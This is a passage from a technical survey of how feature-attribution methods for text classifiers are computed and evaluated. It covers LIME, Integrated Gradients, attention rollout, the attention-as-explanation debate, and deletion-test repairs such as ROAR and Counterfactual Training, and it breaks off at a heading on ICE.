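The classifier for "dull plot brilliant acting" shows what LIME computes. With so many copies that chance plays no part, and no limit on the number of words, the coefficients are:

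| Word | Weight in the classifier | LIME, default kernel width (0.25) | LIME, all copies weighted equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| brilliant | 3 | 0.438 | 0.441 |
| acting | 1 | 0.102 | 0.140 |
| plot | 0 | −0.006 | −0.003 |
| dull | −1 | −0.101 | −0.142 |

Both versions rank the words correctly and would get the top AOPC of 0.568. But "plot" has a small negative score even though the classifier ignores it, because a linear model can't match the sigmoid exactly and some of the error ends up in the coefficient for "plot". The default width gives "acting" and "dull" smaller scores than equal weighting does because it favours copies with few words missing. Most of these still contain "brilliant", which keeps the probability so close to its ceiling that the other words can't change it much.

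#### Sampling noise

LIME draws its copies at random, so two runs on the same text give different scores. Ribeiro and colleagues call the method fairly robust to this noise because it gives less weight to distant copies. But *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns against overlooking the sources of uncertainty in LIME.

A rough calculation suggests that the noise matters in long texts. Suppose a review has 150 distinct words, removing all of them lowers the probability by 0.45, and the linear model's estimate of a copy's probability is typically off by 0.2. With 5,000 copies and the default width, the standard error of each coefficient is about 0.008, but the fall in probability averages only 0.003 per word. A few strong words would stand out, but the rest would be ranked mostly by chance. With 500 copies, the standard error is about three times as large. This fits Nguyen's finding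 that LIME ranked the words of film reviews much worse with 500 copies than with 5,000.

Mardaoui and Garreau prove that the coefficients settle on fixed values as the number of copies grows. Their guarantee is little help in choosing that number, since it requires copies in proportion to d⁹ × exp(10/ν²), and the exponential alone is about 10⁶⁹ at the default width. In practice, LIME needs far fewer copies. When Mardaoui and Garreau ran it 100 times with default settings on texts of 29 and 35 distinct words, the scores clustered around the values the theory predicted.

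#### Kernel width

A narrow kernel makes the explanation depend on copies that are nearly complete, while a wide one gives more influence to copies with most of their words missing. Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose the width. In one of their examples, the score of the word "came" was negative at a width of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2. The width, which most users never change, would therefore affect whether a deletion test removes "came" early or late.

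Although the L in LIME stands for "local", the default gives considerable weight to copies that are far from the original text. Since s is equally likely to be any number from 1 to d, copies lose about half their words on average. A copy missing half its words has a weight of 0.50, and one missing three quarters has a weight of 0.14. LIME's scores therefore depend partly on how the classifier handles texts with many words missing.

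#### Evidence from simple models

Mardaoui and Garreau also checked LIME on classifiers simple enough to analyse. One returns 1 if a review contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything". LIME gives high scores to these three words and scores near zero to the others. For linear models on TF-IDF features (word counts scaled down for words common across the collection), a word's score is about 1.36 times the product of its coefficient and its TF-IDF value. Ribeiro and colleagues had earlier trained logistic regression and decision trees that used at most ten words for any text. LIME recovered over 90% of those words on average.

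These results show that LIME works where the right answer is known, which is the case only for classifiers much simpler than BERT. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if a classifier is highly non-linear even close to the text, there may be no linear model that describes it faithfully. They suggest measuring how well the linear model fits the altered copies and showing users the result.

LIME also takes a lot of computation. Ribeiro and colleagues explained a random forest of 1,000 trees in under three seconds on a laptop, using 5,000 copies, but explaining one prediction of a large image network took them about ten minutes. With the default settings, LIME runs a BERT classifier 5,000 times per text, a thousand times as many runs as ERASER's comprehensiveness metric needs to test the resulting explanation.

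### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan developed Integrated Gradients in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), partly because they distrusted deletion tests. They object that in Samek and colleagues' procedure, a classifier's score may drop simply because the altered image is unlike any it was trained on. They could not think of an experiment that separated the faults of an explanation method from the faults of the model or the effects of altering the data. Instead, they listed axioms, or properties that any attribution method should have, and looked for a method that satisfied them.

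"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks," the 2017 paper that introduced Integrated Gradients, starts from the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes when one input number changes slightly. Gradients take little compute, but they can miss an input that matters. Suppose a function equals x between 0 and 1 and stays at 1 for larger x. At x = 2 the function is flat, so the gradient is zero, even though x is the only reason the output is 1 and not 0. This breaks the paper's sensitivity axiom, which requires a feature to get a non-zero score if the input differs from an uninformative reference input only in that feature and the outputs differ.

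Integrated Gradients avoids the problem by adding up gradients along a straight line from the reference input x′ to the actual input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

F is the classifier's output for the class, and α runs from 0 at the reference input to 1 at the full input. In the example with x = 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average gradient is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives the correct score of 1.

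For a text, xᵢ is one number in a token's embedding, so BERT has 768 scores per token. Their sum is the token's score, which can be positive or negative. Mersha and Kalita (2026, *Explainable AI*) add up the scores this way in a recent extension of the method. Some software also offers a version without the multiplication by (xᵢ − x′ᵢ), which is why the nap sentence had two columns of Integrated Gradients scores.

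#### Completeness and the number of steps

The scores always add up to the difference between the output for the text and the output for the reference input:

IG₁ + IG₂ + … + IGₙ = F(x) − F(x′)

Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness. In the four-word example, let each word's input be 1 if present and 0 if absent, with the empty text as the reference input. Each word's gradient is its weight times the slope of the sigmoid. The average slope along the path is (0.953 − 0.500)/3 = 0.151, so "brilliant" scores 0.453, "acting" 0.151, "plot" 0 and "dull" −0.151. These scores add up to 0.453, exactly how much the probability falls when all four words are deleted. The slope at the full text is only 0.045, so plain gradients would add up to less than a third of 0.453.

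Computers replace the integral with a sum over m evenly spaced points:

IGᵢ ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (1/m) × [the sum for k = 1 to m of ∂F(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))/∂xᵢ]

In the example, three steps give a total of 0.347, 20 steps give 0.437 and 300 steps give 0.452. Completeness means the scores should add up to the difference in output, so if they don't, m is too small. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the total to within 5%, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. Each step takes one gradient computation, so Integrated Gradients usually takes far less computation than LIME, but it needs access to the model's internals.

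Scores can pass the completeness check, which shows only that their sum is accurate, and still differ from the effects of deletion. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x₁, x₂), with a reference input of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Along the straight path between them, x₁ is always the smaller number, so Integrated Gradients gives it the whole score of 1 and gives x₂ nothing. But setting either number to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0. SHAP's averaging gives each of them 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues consider it somewhat subjective to prefer either answer, but a deletion test would count x₂ as important.

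They also argued that their axioms single out Integrated Gradients. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers have since found counterexamples to these uniqueness claims. The paper proves that other sets of axioms do single out Integrated Gradients among a class of attribution methods. None of these proofs determines which reference input to use.

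#### The reference input

Sundararajan and colleagues used a black picture as the reference input for images. For text, they recommended setting every embedding to zero, reasoning that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings. They admitted that an all-zero embedding isn't a valid input to a text network. *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019) described the choice of reference input as an open research question.

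BERT has two alternatives that are at least real tokens. The padding token fills out short texts so that the computer can process several at once. The network normally ignores it, so it has had little training in interpreting a reference input made of padding. The mask token played a larger part in BERT's first round of training, but BERT learned to treat it as a word to be predicted rather than as the absence of a word.

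The choice of reference input affects the scores even in the four-word example. If the classifier gives each padding token a weight of −0.25, four padding tokens have a probability of 0.269. With them as the reference input, "brilliant" scores 0.555, "acting" 0.214, "plot" 0.043 and "dull" −0.128. "Plot" now has a positive score because its weight is higher than padding's. The ranking stays the same here because every word's weight relative to padding rises by the same amount, but with a transformer the ranking could change.

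#### Paths between words

BERT's token embeddings are isolated points, so almost every point on the path from the zero vector to the embedding of "brilliant" corresponds to no word. The classifier was never trained on such inputs. Its gradients there may be large, small or in the wrong direction without affecting how it handles real text, but Integrated Gradients adds them all up. Using a real token as the reference input makes the starting point a real embedding, but almost all the points after it still correspond to no word.

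Discretized variants of Integrated Gradients replace the straight line with a path that bends through points close to the embeddings of real words. They still compute the gradient at each point and multiply it by the length of the step. Under Sundararajan and colleagues' theory, any smooth path from the reference input to the text preserves completeness, but a bent path no longer guarantees equal scores for two words that play interchangeable roles. These variants also require a choice of which words to pass through, and the intermediate words may form a very strange sentence even if each is close to something in the vocabulary.

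### Attention rollout

By a transformer's last layer, the vector at each position contains a mixture of information from the whole text. The CLS token's attention weights in that layer therefore may not show which words influenced the prediction, even though the classifier bases its answer on that token. For example, a large weight on the position of "plot" may reflect information that came from "brilliant" several layers earlier.

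Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to trace the information back to the original tokens. The method has four steps:

1. In each layer, average the attention weights over all the heads (BERT's 12 separate sets of weights). This gives one table A per layer.
2. Add the identity matrix I, which has 1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere. It stands for the residual connection, through which each token's old vector is carried over and added to the new information.
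3. Divide by two, so that each row adds up to 1 again: Ã = 0.5A + 0.5I.
4. Multiply the tables across layers, with the last layer on the left: R = Ã_L × … × Ã₂ × Ã₁.

The CLS row of R contains the scores. For a text of two tokens and a network of two layers, suppose the averaged tables are

A₁ = [[0.6, 0.4], [0.2, 0.8]] and A₂ = [[0.5, 0.5], [0.1, 0.9]]

Adding the identity and halving gives

Ã₁ = [[0.8, 0.2], [0.1, 0.9]] and Ã₂ = [[0.75, 0.25], [0.05, 0.95]]

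Information from the first input token can reach the first token's final vector through the first position in the middle layer (0.75 × 0.8 = 0.600) or through the second (0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025). These add up to 0.625. The same calculation for the second input token gives 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.375, so the first token's rollout is [0.625, 0.375].

The ranking in this example depends on the residual connection. Last-layer attention alone gives a tie, [0.5, 0.5]. Multiplying A₂ by A₁ without the identity gives [0.4, 0.6], which puts the second token ahead. Abnar and Zuidema's formula weights the old vector and the new information equally in every layer, but a real network may mix them in other proportions.

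#### What rollout leaves out

Rollout uses only attention weights, so its scores don't depend on the class or show whether a word supports or opposes it. For a given text, rollout scores the words identically for "positive" and "negative", even though in a two-class problem any word that supports one class must oppose the other.

Mersha and Kalita point out that rollout omits the value vectors and feed-forward layers. Attention weights control how much of each token's value vector, a transformed copy of its current vector, enters the mixture, so even a large weight passes on almost nothing if the value vector is close to zero. The feed-forward layers then transform each token's vector separately, but rollout treats them as if they changed nothing. Mersha and Kalita also list residual connections among the omissions, although rollout represents these in simplified form with the identity matrix.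 Chefer and colleagues later refined the method by weighting attention with gradients, according to *Attention Rollout*, an online demonstration with a RoBERTa sentiment classifier.

Rollout takes very little compute, since it needs only one run of the classifier and some matrix multiplication. It uses no random sampling or reference input. CLS and the other special tokens receive a share of the scores, so the tester has to drop them before ranking the words for a deletion test.

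#### The original test

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on verb-number prediction, in which a network reads the start of a sentence and predicts whether the next verb is singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", the verb should be singular because it agrees with "key", not "cabinets". They trained a six-layer transformer that got 96% of cases right. In 2,000 sentences, they replaced one token at a time with an "unknown" token and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer changed. They used rank correlation to compare these changes with the attention scores.

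| Scores for the CLS token | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 (last) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.69 | −0.11 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Attention rollout | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

In the last layer, rollout did far better than raw attention (0.71 against 0.29). But raw attention from the first layer reached 0.69, so much of rollout's advantage came from comparing it with raw attention from a poorly chosen layer. When Abnar and Zuidema compared the scores with gradients instead of single-token replacement, the last-layer results were closer, at 0.54 for rollout and 0.46 for raw attention.

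Verb number usually depends on one word, whereas sentiment can depend on many. On 100 SST-2 sentences with a DistilBERT classifier, the last-layer correlation with gradients was 0.13 for rollout and 0.09 for raw attention, so neither predicts the gradients well. This was Abnar and Zuidema's only correlation test on a sentiment classifier, so their paper gives little reason to expect rollout to do well in deletion tests on reviews. They also urge caution because the method makes many simplifying assumptions.

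Abnar and Zuidema also proposed attention flow, which treats attention weights as the capacities of pipes and computes the most information that could travel from each token. Its scores agreed with those from single-token replacement about as well as rollout's did, and agreed somewhat better with gradient scores. Attention flow is much slower, because its computing time grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens, while rollout's grows with the square.

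### The dispute over attention as explanation

Rollout appeared during a debate about whether attention weights explain anything. Sundararajan and colleagues had already noted that a word can affect the output of a network with attention through other routes. The debate intensified in 2019, mostly over recurrent networks. These networks read a text word by word, updating a running summary, and then combine the results with a single attention layer.

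Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, asked whether attention weights agree with other measures of importance. They compared the weights with gradients and with the effect of leaving out one word at a time, using Kendall's τ, another rank correlation. The average correlation between attention and gradients was about 0.35 on SST-2's parent dataset, 0.44 on IMDB, and as low as 0.07 for one class of newsgroup posts. The gradient and leave-one-out scores agreed better with each other than either did with attention. In a simpler network that doesn't mix information between words before the attention layer, the correlation between attention and gradients was 0.60 to 0.79 on the same kinds of task.

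In their second experiment, Jain and Wallace looked for different attention weights that would give the same prediction. One negative film review contained the phrase "what a waste of time", and the network put most of its attention on "waste". They found other weights that favoured "was" and left the predicted probability at 0.01. They argued that if two contradictory heatmaps go with the same prediction, neither can be presented as the reason for it. A revised version of *Attention is not Explanation* (2019) reports such alternatives for a large share of texts, with predictions in the classification tasks moving by no more than 0.01. Hospital notes from patients whom the network labelled diabetic, correctly or incorrectly, were an exception. A few words in these notes usually indicated the diagnosis, and shifting attention away from them changed the prediction.

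*Is Attention Interpretable?* reached a similar conclusion with a method closer to a deletion curve. Serrano and Smith ranked attention weights and set them to zero in order, highest first, until the network changed its answer. Ranking by attention usually beat random order. But in every network that mixed information between words, the texts that flipped sooner under a gradient ranking outnumbered those that flipped sooner under an attention ranking by at least 1.6 to 1. In networks without mixing, attention did as well as gradients or better. Removing a single weight often had little effect. In one set of networks, the answer stayed the same in 84% to 90% of texts whether they removed the largest weight or a random one.

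Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the search for alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had changed the weights separately for each text while keeping the rest of the network fixed. A review with 179 words has 179 weights to adjust and only one number to preserve, so it is not surprising that they found alternatives. Finding them doesn't show that any trained network would produce those weights.

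Wiegreffe and Pinter first checked whether the networks needed attention by giving every word the same attention weight. On AG News, the F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. They concluded that such datasets are useless for the debate because "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". They then trained whole networks to imitate the original's predictions while distributing attention differently. The networks managed this, but their attention moved less than in Jain and Wallace's experiment for the same change in prediction.

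Another test gave fixed attention weights to a simple network that processes each word separately, and measured how well the network learned the task.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Taken from the original recurrent network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
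| Taken from the network trained to imitate it | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped the simple network on all four tasks, and the imitator's weights were much worse on three. Attention therefore carries information about which words matter for the task, but this result doesn't show which words the original network used for a particular prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter say that whether attention explains a prediction depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one, and they advise against treating attention as the one true explanation.

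The disagreement matters less for deletion tests than the titles suggest. It concerns whether alternative attention weights discredit the original ones, while a deletion test only measures whether the highest-scored words move the prediction most. On that point, Wiegreffe and Pinter found the evidence against attention convincing. The results for networks with and without mixing also support Abnar and Zuidema's reason for tracing attention back to the input, though not their specific method.

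Later work tried to make attention weights better explanations. *Order in the Court* (2021) lists methods that make the weights sparser, guide them during training, or account for the size of the vectors that the weights multiply. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) treats attention weights as a source of hypotheses, which researchers must confirm by intervening in the model.

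### Attention, gradients and LIME in one formula

Experiments had shown that the methods disagree, but not exactly why. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, worked it out for a transformer-like classifier with a single attention layer. With one head, its output is

f = α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + … + α_T u_T

Here α_t is the CLS token's attention weight on token t, and u_t is the contribution of that token's value vector after the final layer. The sign of u_t matches the label it pushes towards, "positive" or "negative".

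An attention-based explanation reports α_t and ignores u_t. For long texts, LIME's score is approximately

1.5 × (α_t u_t − α_h u_h)

where h stands for the "unknown" token that replaces deleted words in this version of LIME. Suppose "the" has an attention weight of 0.30 and a contribution of 0, "dull" has 0.15 and −2, and "brilliant" has 0.10 and +4. Attention ranks them the, dull, brilliant. If the replacement token contributes nothing, LIME's scores are 0 for "the", −0.45 for "dull" and 0.60 for "brilliant", which put "brilliant" first and "dull" last.

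The gradient for a token is also proportional to α_t, but it has two parts. One describes how changing the token's embedding would change its contribution. The other describes how that change would shift attention towards or away from the token, and it matters most when the token's contribution is far from the average. The shared factor of α_t helps explain why Jain and Wallace found some correlation between attention and gradients, particularly in simple networks.

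Lopardo and colleagues conclude that LIME and gradient-based methods capture more than attention weights do, because both account for what the network does with a token after attending to it. Their proofs cover neither Integrated Gradients nor rollout, and their model lacks BERT's residual connections and feed-forward layers. In a model with several layers, the approximations could get worse at each layer. But rollout, like attention weights, ignores u_t, because multiplying attention tables together adds no information about value vectors.

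### Overlap with the deletion test

The table compares the three methods as a tester would meet them.

| | LIME | Integrated Gradients | Attention rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Predictions only | Gradients | Attention weights |
| Runs per text | 5,000 by default | Usually 20 to 300, with gradients | 1 |
| Negative scores | Yes | Yes | No |
| Depends on the class | Yes | Yes | No |
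| Main settings | Number of copies, kernel width, replacement for deleted words | Reference input, number of steps | Share given to the residual connection |

LIME has the most in common with the test, because it fits its scores to the effects of deleting words. Mardaoui and Garreau show that, when the kernel is wide, a word's score is roughly the average prediction for copies that contain it, minus the average for copies that contain a typical word. A deletion curve measures the same kind of effect along one sequence of deletions. If a classifier makes odd predictions for texts with gaps, LIME's scores reflect those predictions and do better on the test as a result.

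LIME's advantage is greatest when LIME and the tester remove words in the same way. In Lopardo and colleagues' formula, a word scores near zero if it contributes about as much as the token that replaces it. A LIME explanation that replaces words with the "unknown" token may therefore undervalue a word that matters when the tester deletes or masks it instead.

If the reference input for Integrated Gradients is a text made up entirely of mask tokens, and the tester also replaces words with masks, the deletion curve ends at the reference input. By completeness, the scores then add up to the total fall from start to finish, p₀ − p_N. They need not do so if the reference input is zero embeddings and the tester deletes words from the text. Even when the endpoints match, the inputs between them differ, because a deletion curve has removed half the words by its midpoint, while the straight path of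 Integrated Gradients has half faded every word.

Attention rollout uses only the intact text, so it has no replacement token or reference input that the test might also use. If LIME does better than rollout in a test that removes words the same way LIME does, part of the margin may come from that shared method. A tester can check this by repeating the comparison with a different way of removing words.

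## From 2018: What deleting words does to the model's input

The main objection to deletion tests, which Sundararajan and colleagues raised in 2017, is that the probability may fall because a sentence with missing words is out-of-distribution input, not because the model has lost evidence. Other researchers then measured the problem and tried to fix the tests by retraining the classifier, getting it used to missing words, or filling the gaps with other words.

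### Confident answers to meaningless text

Removing words can also leave a model too confident. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) repeatedly removed the least important remaining word from a text for as long as the model's answer stayed the same, a method they called input reduction. In SQuAD, a task where a model finds the answer to a question in a paragraph, the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" shrank to "did". The model still gave the right answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

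The average SQuAD question shrank to 2.3 words. On SNLI, where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, the second sentence shrank to an average of 1.5 words. People's score on SQuAD fell from 81 to 32 out of 100 when they saw only the shortened questions. When they had to choose between a shortened question and a random selection of words from the same question, they picked each about equally often.

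Remnants like these score well on sufficiency. Keeping only "did" gives a sufficiency of 0.78 − 0.91 = −0.13, which is better than the 0 for keeping the whole question. But the model's answer to "did" alone is weak evidence of how it used the other words in the full question.

Feng and colleagues attributed some odd results to the model rather than the explanation methods. In "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?", "Broncos" was the first word removed. Without it no reader could tell which team the question was about, yet the model's confidence stayed at about 0.9. A low score for "Broncos" was therefore faithful to a model that made little use of the name. In other questions, the scores were unstable. "Advertisement" went from the most important word to the least important after the removal of one other word. A deletion curve that follows a ranking of the full text can't take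 account of such shifts.

Feng and colleagues traced the problem to overconfidence, since ordinary training never trains a model to lower its confidence on nonsense. They fine-tuned their models to spread probability evenly over the possible answers when given a remnant. Accuracy on normal text hardly changed, but the fix was only partial. The average remnant grew from 2.3 words to 5.0 on SQuAD, but only from 1.5 to 2.2 on SNLI.

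### What a fall in probability measures

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, found the opposite error in images, where a classifier failed although most of the evidence was still there. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with the average colour, a standard network's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.5%. Most of the first network's drop therefore happened because the damaged photographs were unlike those it was trained on. The figures may not carry over to text, because neighbouring pixels are more redundant than neighbouring words.

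In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) thought this argument missed the main problem, which is that the size of a fall in probability depends on things nobody expects an explanation to reflect. They pointed out that the cause of the fall is never in doubt for one particular trained model, because the tester replaced some tokens.

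Their example is a BERT classifier that learns the sentiment of single words. Masking the only word turns every input into the same mask token, which was absent from fine-tuning, so the classifier's output for it depends largely on random starting values and training settings. Suppose two training runs both give "good" a probability of 0.95 for "positive", but one gives the mask token 0.90 and the other 0.20. Masking "good" then lowers the probability by 0.05 in one run and by 0.75 in the other, although both learned the same thing about "good". Hase and colleagues call the resulting explanations socially misaligned, Jacovi and Goldberg's term for explanations that convey something different from what people think they do. The argument applies both to deletion tests and to explanation methods that delete words, such as LIME.

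### Removal operators compared

If unfamiliar text is the problem, some removal operators may be less harmful than others. Hase and colleagues compared five:

- cutting the tokens out of the text
- replacing them with the mask token
- replacing their embeddings with zeros
- attention masking, which leaves the tokens in place but sets the attention on them to zero, so that no other token takes in information from them
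- averaging the classifier's predictions over replacement words suggested by a language model

The experiment used BERT and RoBERTa classifiers trained on SNLI and SST-2, ten times each with different random seeds. Every operator removed the same random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens, so any difference in accuracy came from the operator. Mask tokens and attention masking gave the highest accuracy, up to 5.5 percentage points above the next operator. Zero embeddings were up to 10.5 points worse than mask tokens, and cutting tokens out was up to 4.7 points worse than attention masking. Averaging over suggested words was regularly more than 10 points below the best operator.

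The last result is surprising, because suggested words should produce the most natural text. But accuracy can fall either because the text looks strange to the classifier or because the new words add evidence of their own, as when a language model fills the gap in "a ___ film" with "terrible". Accuracy alone can't distinguish these causes, so the comparison is more informative about the other four operators, which add no new words.

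Attention masking also worked well in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026), which applied it to a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans. Painting the removed regions black gave areas under the deletion curve between 0.346 and 0.358 for six explanation methods and 0.355 for random order, so the test barely separated the methods from random order. With attention masking, the same six methods had areas from 0.336 to 0.417, and random order had an area of 0.512. Attention rollout, also tested with attention masking, had an area of 0.413.

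Mask tokens remain common in tests on text, even when researchers know the risk. Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde (2026), in *Behind the [MASK]*, used Integrated Gradients to explain BERT classifiers that detect dementia from speech transcripts. When they masked the 5% of tokens with the highest scores for dementia, a standard BERT classifier's predicted probability of dementia fell by 0.026 on average. When they masked the top 50%, it fell by only 0.007. They warn that results at 50% masking may partly reflect the classifier's sensitivity to unfamiliar input.

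### Retraining after removal: ROAR and Recursive ROAR

Hooker and colleagues proposed a more thorough repair called ROAR, for "remove and retrain":

1. Train a model and compute attributions for every training and test example.
2. Replace the highest-scored 10% of each example with an uninformative value. Make further versions of the dataset with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% replaced.
3. Train new models from scratch on each version and measure their accuracy.
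4. Compare the result with removal in random order. A better explanation method causes a larger fall.

Hooker and colleagues tested the effect of retraining on a made-up dataset in which only four of the 16 features carried information. They ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the useless ones first, and removed them in that order. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as if the ranking were good, but with retraining it stayed level until all 12 useless features, 75% of the total, had been removed.

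On three large photograph collections, Integrated Gradients did worse than random order at every level of removal, although it had appeared to work in the same test without retraining. Squaring the scores, which makes large negative scores count as important, made it do slightly better than random order, so part of the failure came from how the ranking treated signs. The experiments required 540 modified datasets, with five networks trained on each.

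In *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021) adapted ROAR to text, using mask tokens. They first had to address a problem with repeated evidence. In "The movie is great. I really liked it", a model may rely on "great" alone, and a faithful attribution would then rank "great" first. But once "great" is masked, a retrained model can learn to use "liked", so accuracy stays high and the attribution seems to have failed. Their solution, Recursive ROAR, masks 10% of the tokens, retrains the model, computes new attributions from the retrained model, and uses them to choose the next 10% to mask. The new attributions should rank "liked" first, so that it is masked in the next round.

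They summarised each curve in one number:

score = (area between the random curve and the method's curve) / (area between the random curve and the performance with every token masked)

A score of 0% means the ranking did no better than random order, and 100% means that performance collapsed immediately. The table gives scores for Integrated Gradients and for attention weights, which come from a recurrent network with a single attention layer. Madsen and colleagues left out attention rollout because of the computation it takes and the need to choose a layer. Anemia and Diabetes are sets of hospital notes, and the three bAbI tasks are artificial questions that require one, two or three sentences to answer.

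| Dataset | Attention, recurrent network | Integrated Gradients, recurrent network | Integrated Gradients, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 15.7% | 37.8% | 32.9% |
| IMDB | 29.8% | 32.5% | 35.1% |
| SNLI | 36.5% | −13.9% | 56.7% |
| Anemia | 7.6% | 4.9% | 12.5% |
| Diabetes | 66.5% | 11.4% | 26.1% |
| bAbI-1 | 66.5% | 59.1% | 48.2% |
| bAbI-2 | 75.4% | 34.6% | 42.0% |
| bAbI-3 | 77.7% | 25.9% | −27.9% |

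Integrated Gradients did much better here than on photographs, and beat random order on seven of the eight datasets with RoBERTa. Its results depended heavily on the model and the task. On SNLI, it did worse than random order with the recurrent network but scored best of all methods with RoBERTa. Attention beat it on six datasets, but not on the two sentiment datasets. With RoBERTa, plain gradients scored higher than Integrated Gradients on five of the eight datasets and required about a fiftieth of the computation.

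The negative score on bAbI-3 may be partly an artefact. Madsen and colleagues computed attributions for the correct label, so the pattern of masks can reveal that label. If "bad" is masked only in negative reviews, an unmasked "bad" indicates a positive review, and a retrained model can learn this. Performance on bAbI-3 did rise slightly partway through the masking. Madsen and colleagues argue that such leaks can make an explanation method look less faithful than it is, but cannot make it look more faithful.

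ROAR's computing time also limits which methods it can test, because every round needs attributions for the whole training set. For RoBERTa on IMDB, the full procedure took about ten minutes with plain gradients and over two hours with Integrated Gradients. The comparison did not include LIME, which, with its default 5,000 copies per text, would need 86 million classifier runs to explain the 17,212 training reviews once.

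#### Whether a retrained model can test an explanation

The obvious objection to ROAR is that the attributions explain the original model's predictions, not the retrained model's. Hooker and colleagues reply that if accuracy falls after retraining, the removed inputs were very probably informative to the original model too. If accuracy doesn't fall, either the inputs were uninformative or other inputs carried the same information.

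The reply is only partly convincing. A fall after retraining shows that the removed tokens carried information about the labels that the remaining tokens could not replace, but the original model may have used different information. A list of the words most correlated with each label, compiled without looking at any model, could score well in ROAR. And if a model relied on "spielberg" when the rest of the review made the sentiment obvious, an attribution that exposed this would gain little in its ROAR score, because a retrained model could predict the sentiment without the name. Madsen and colleagues accept that Recursive ROAR evaluates explanations for a type of model on a task, not for one particular trained model. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports that ROAR's scores for images are persistently biased according to how blurry the heatmaps are.

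### Teaching the classifier to expect gaps

A fix that takes less computation is to train the classifier once on both complete and damaged texts, then run an ordinary deletion test on it. In what they call Counterfactual Training, Hase and colleagues doubled each training batch by adding a copy of every text with most of its tokens removed at random and the label unchanged. This lowered accuracy on complete texts by an average of 0.7 percentage points over six datasets. On damaged texts, it raised accuracy by up to 22.9 points, and the differences between removal operators almost disappeared.

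The training also changed the scores of explanation methods. The table shows comprehensiveness in percentage points for BERT when attention masking is used to remove words. BoolQ, FEVER, MultiRC and Evidence Inference all pair a question or claim with a longer document.

| Dataset | LIME, standard training | Integrated Gradients, standard training | LIME, Counterfactual Training | Integrated Gradients, Counterfactual Training |
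|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 82.2 | 34.0 | 75.3 | 43.2 |
| BoolQ | 52.0 | 16.8 | 36.3 | 12.2 |
| Evidence Inference | 47.6 | 26.5 | 34.0 | 20.9 |
| FEVER | 33.9 | 17.8 | 22.1 | 13.7 |
| MultiRC | 39.8 | 15.5 | 28.6 | 11.8 |

LIME stayed ahead on every dataset, but its lead over Integrated Gradients shrank by between a third and a half. Its lead in sufficiency also shrank on all five datasets. LIME built its copies with attention masking, the same operator as the test, so the result is consistent with the suspicion that it benefits from a classifier's odd responses to missing words. Part of the change arose simply because nearly all the comprehensiveness scores fell, which left less room for differences between methods. Hase and colleagues explain the fall by noting that tokens whose removal sends the probability to an extreme are easier to find when the damaged texts are unfamiliar.

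Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, extended the idea to any amount of masking. RoBERTa's pretraining masks only about 15% of tokens, while a deletion curve runs from 0% to 100%. During fine-tuning, they left half of each batch intact and masked a random share of the tokens in each remaining text, with all shares from 0% to 100% equally likely.

They also checked whether the masked test texts were still out of distribution. They compared the model's internal vectors for these texts with those for masked validation texts, and measured how unusual the test texts were. This check can detect a problem but can't prove that none exists. To test an explanation method, they masked the top tokens, recomputed the scores on the masked text, and repeated, as in Recursive ROAR but without retraining. Over 16 datasets, methods that score tokens by masking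 them were generally more faithful than gradient-based methods. The training itself helped the masking methods because their scores no longer depended on how the model reacted to unfamiliar text.

In *F-Fidelity* (2024), Zheng, Shirani and colleagues likewise fine-tune the model to cope with altered inputs. To check their test, they damaged an explanation method's scores by increasing amounts, so they knew the correct order of the damaged versions in advance. Their test recovered this order better than existing tests did on images, time series and text.

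These repairs need far less training than ROAR, but they still require changing the model. If an organisation deploys the fine-tuned version, the test applies directly to the model in use. If it has already deployed a standard classifier, the fine-tuned copy is a different model, so the objection to ROAR still applies, though less strongly.

### ICE: two operators and a random comparison

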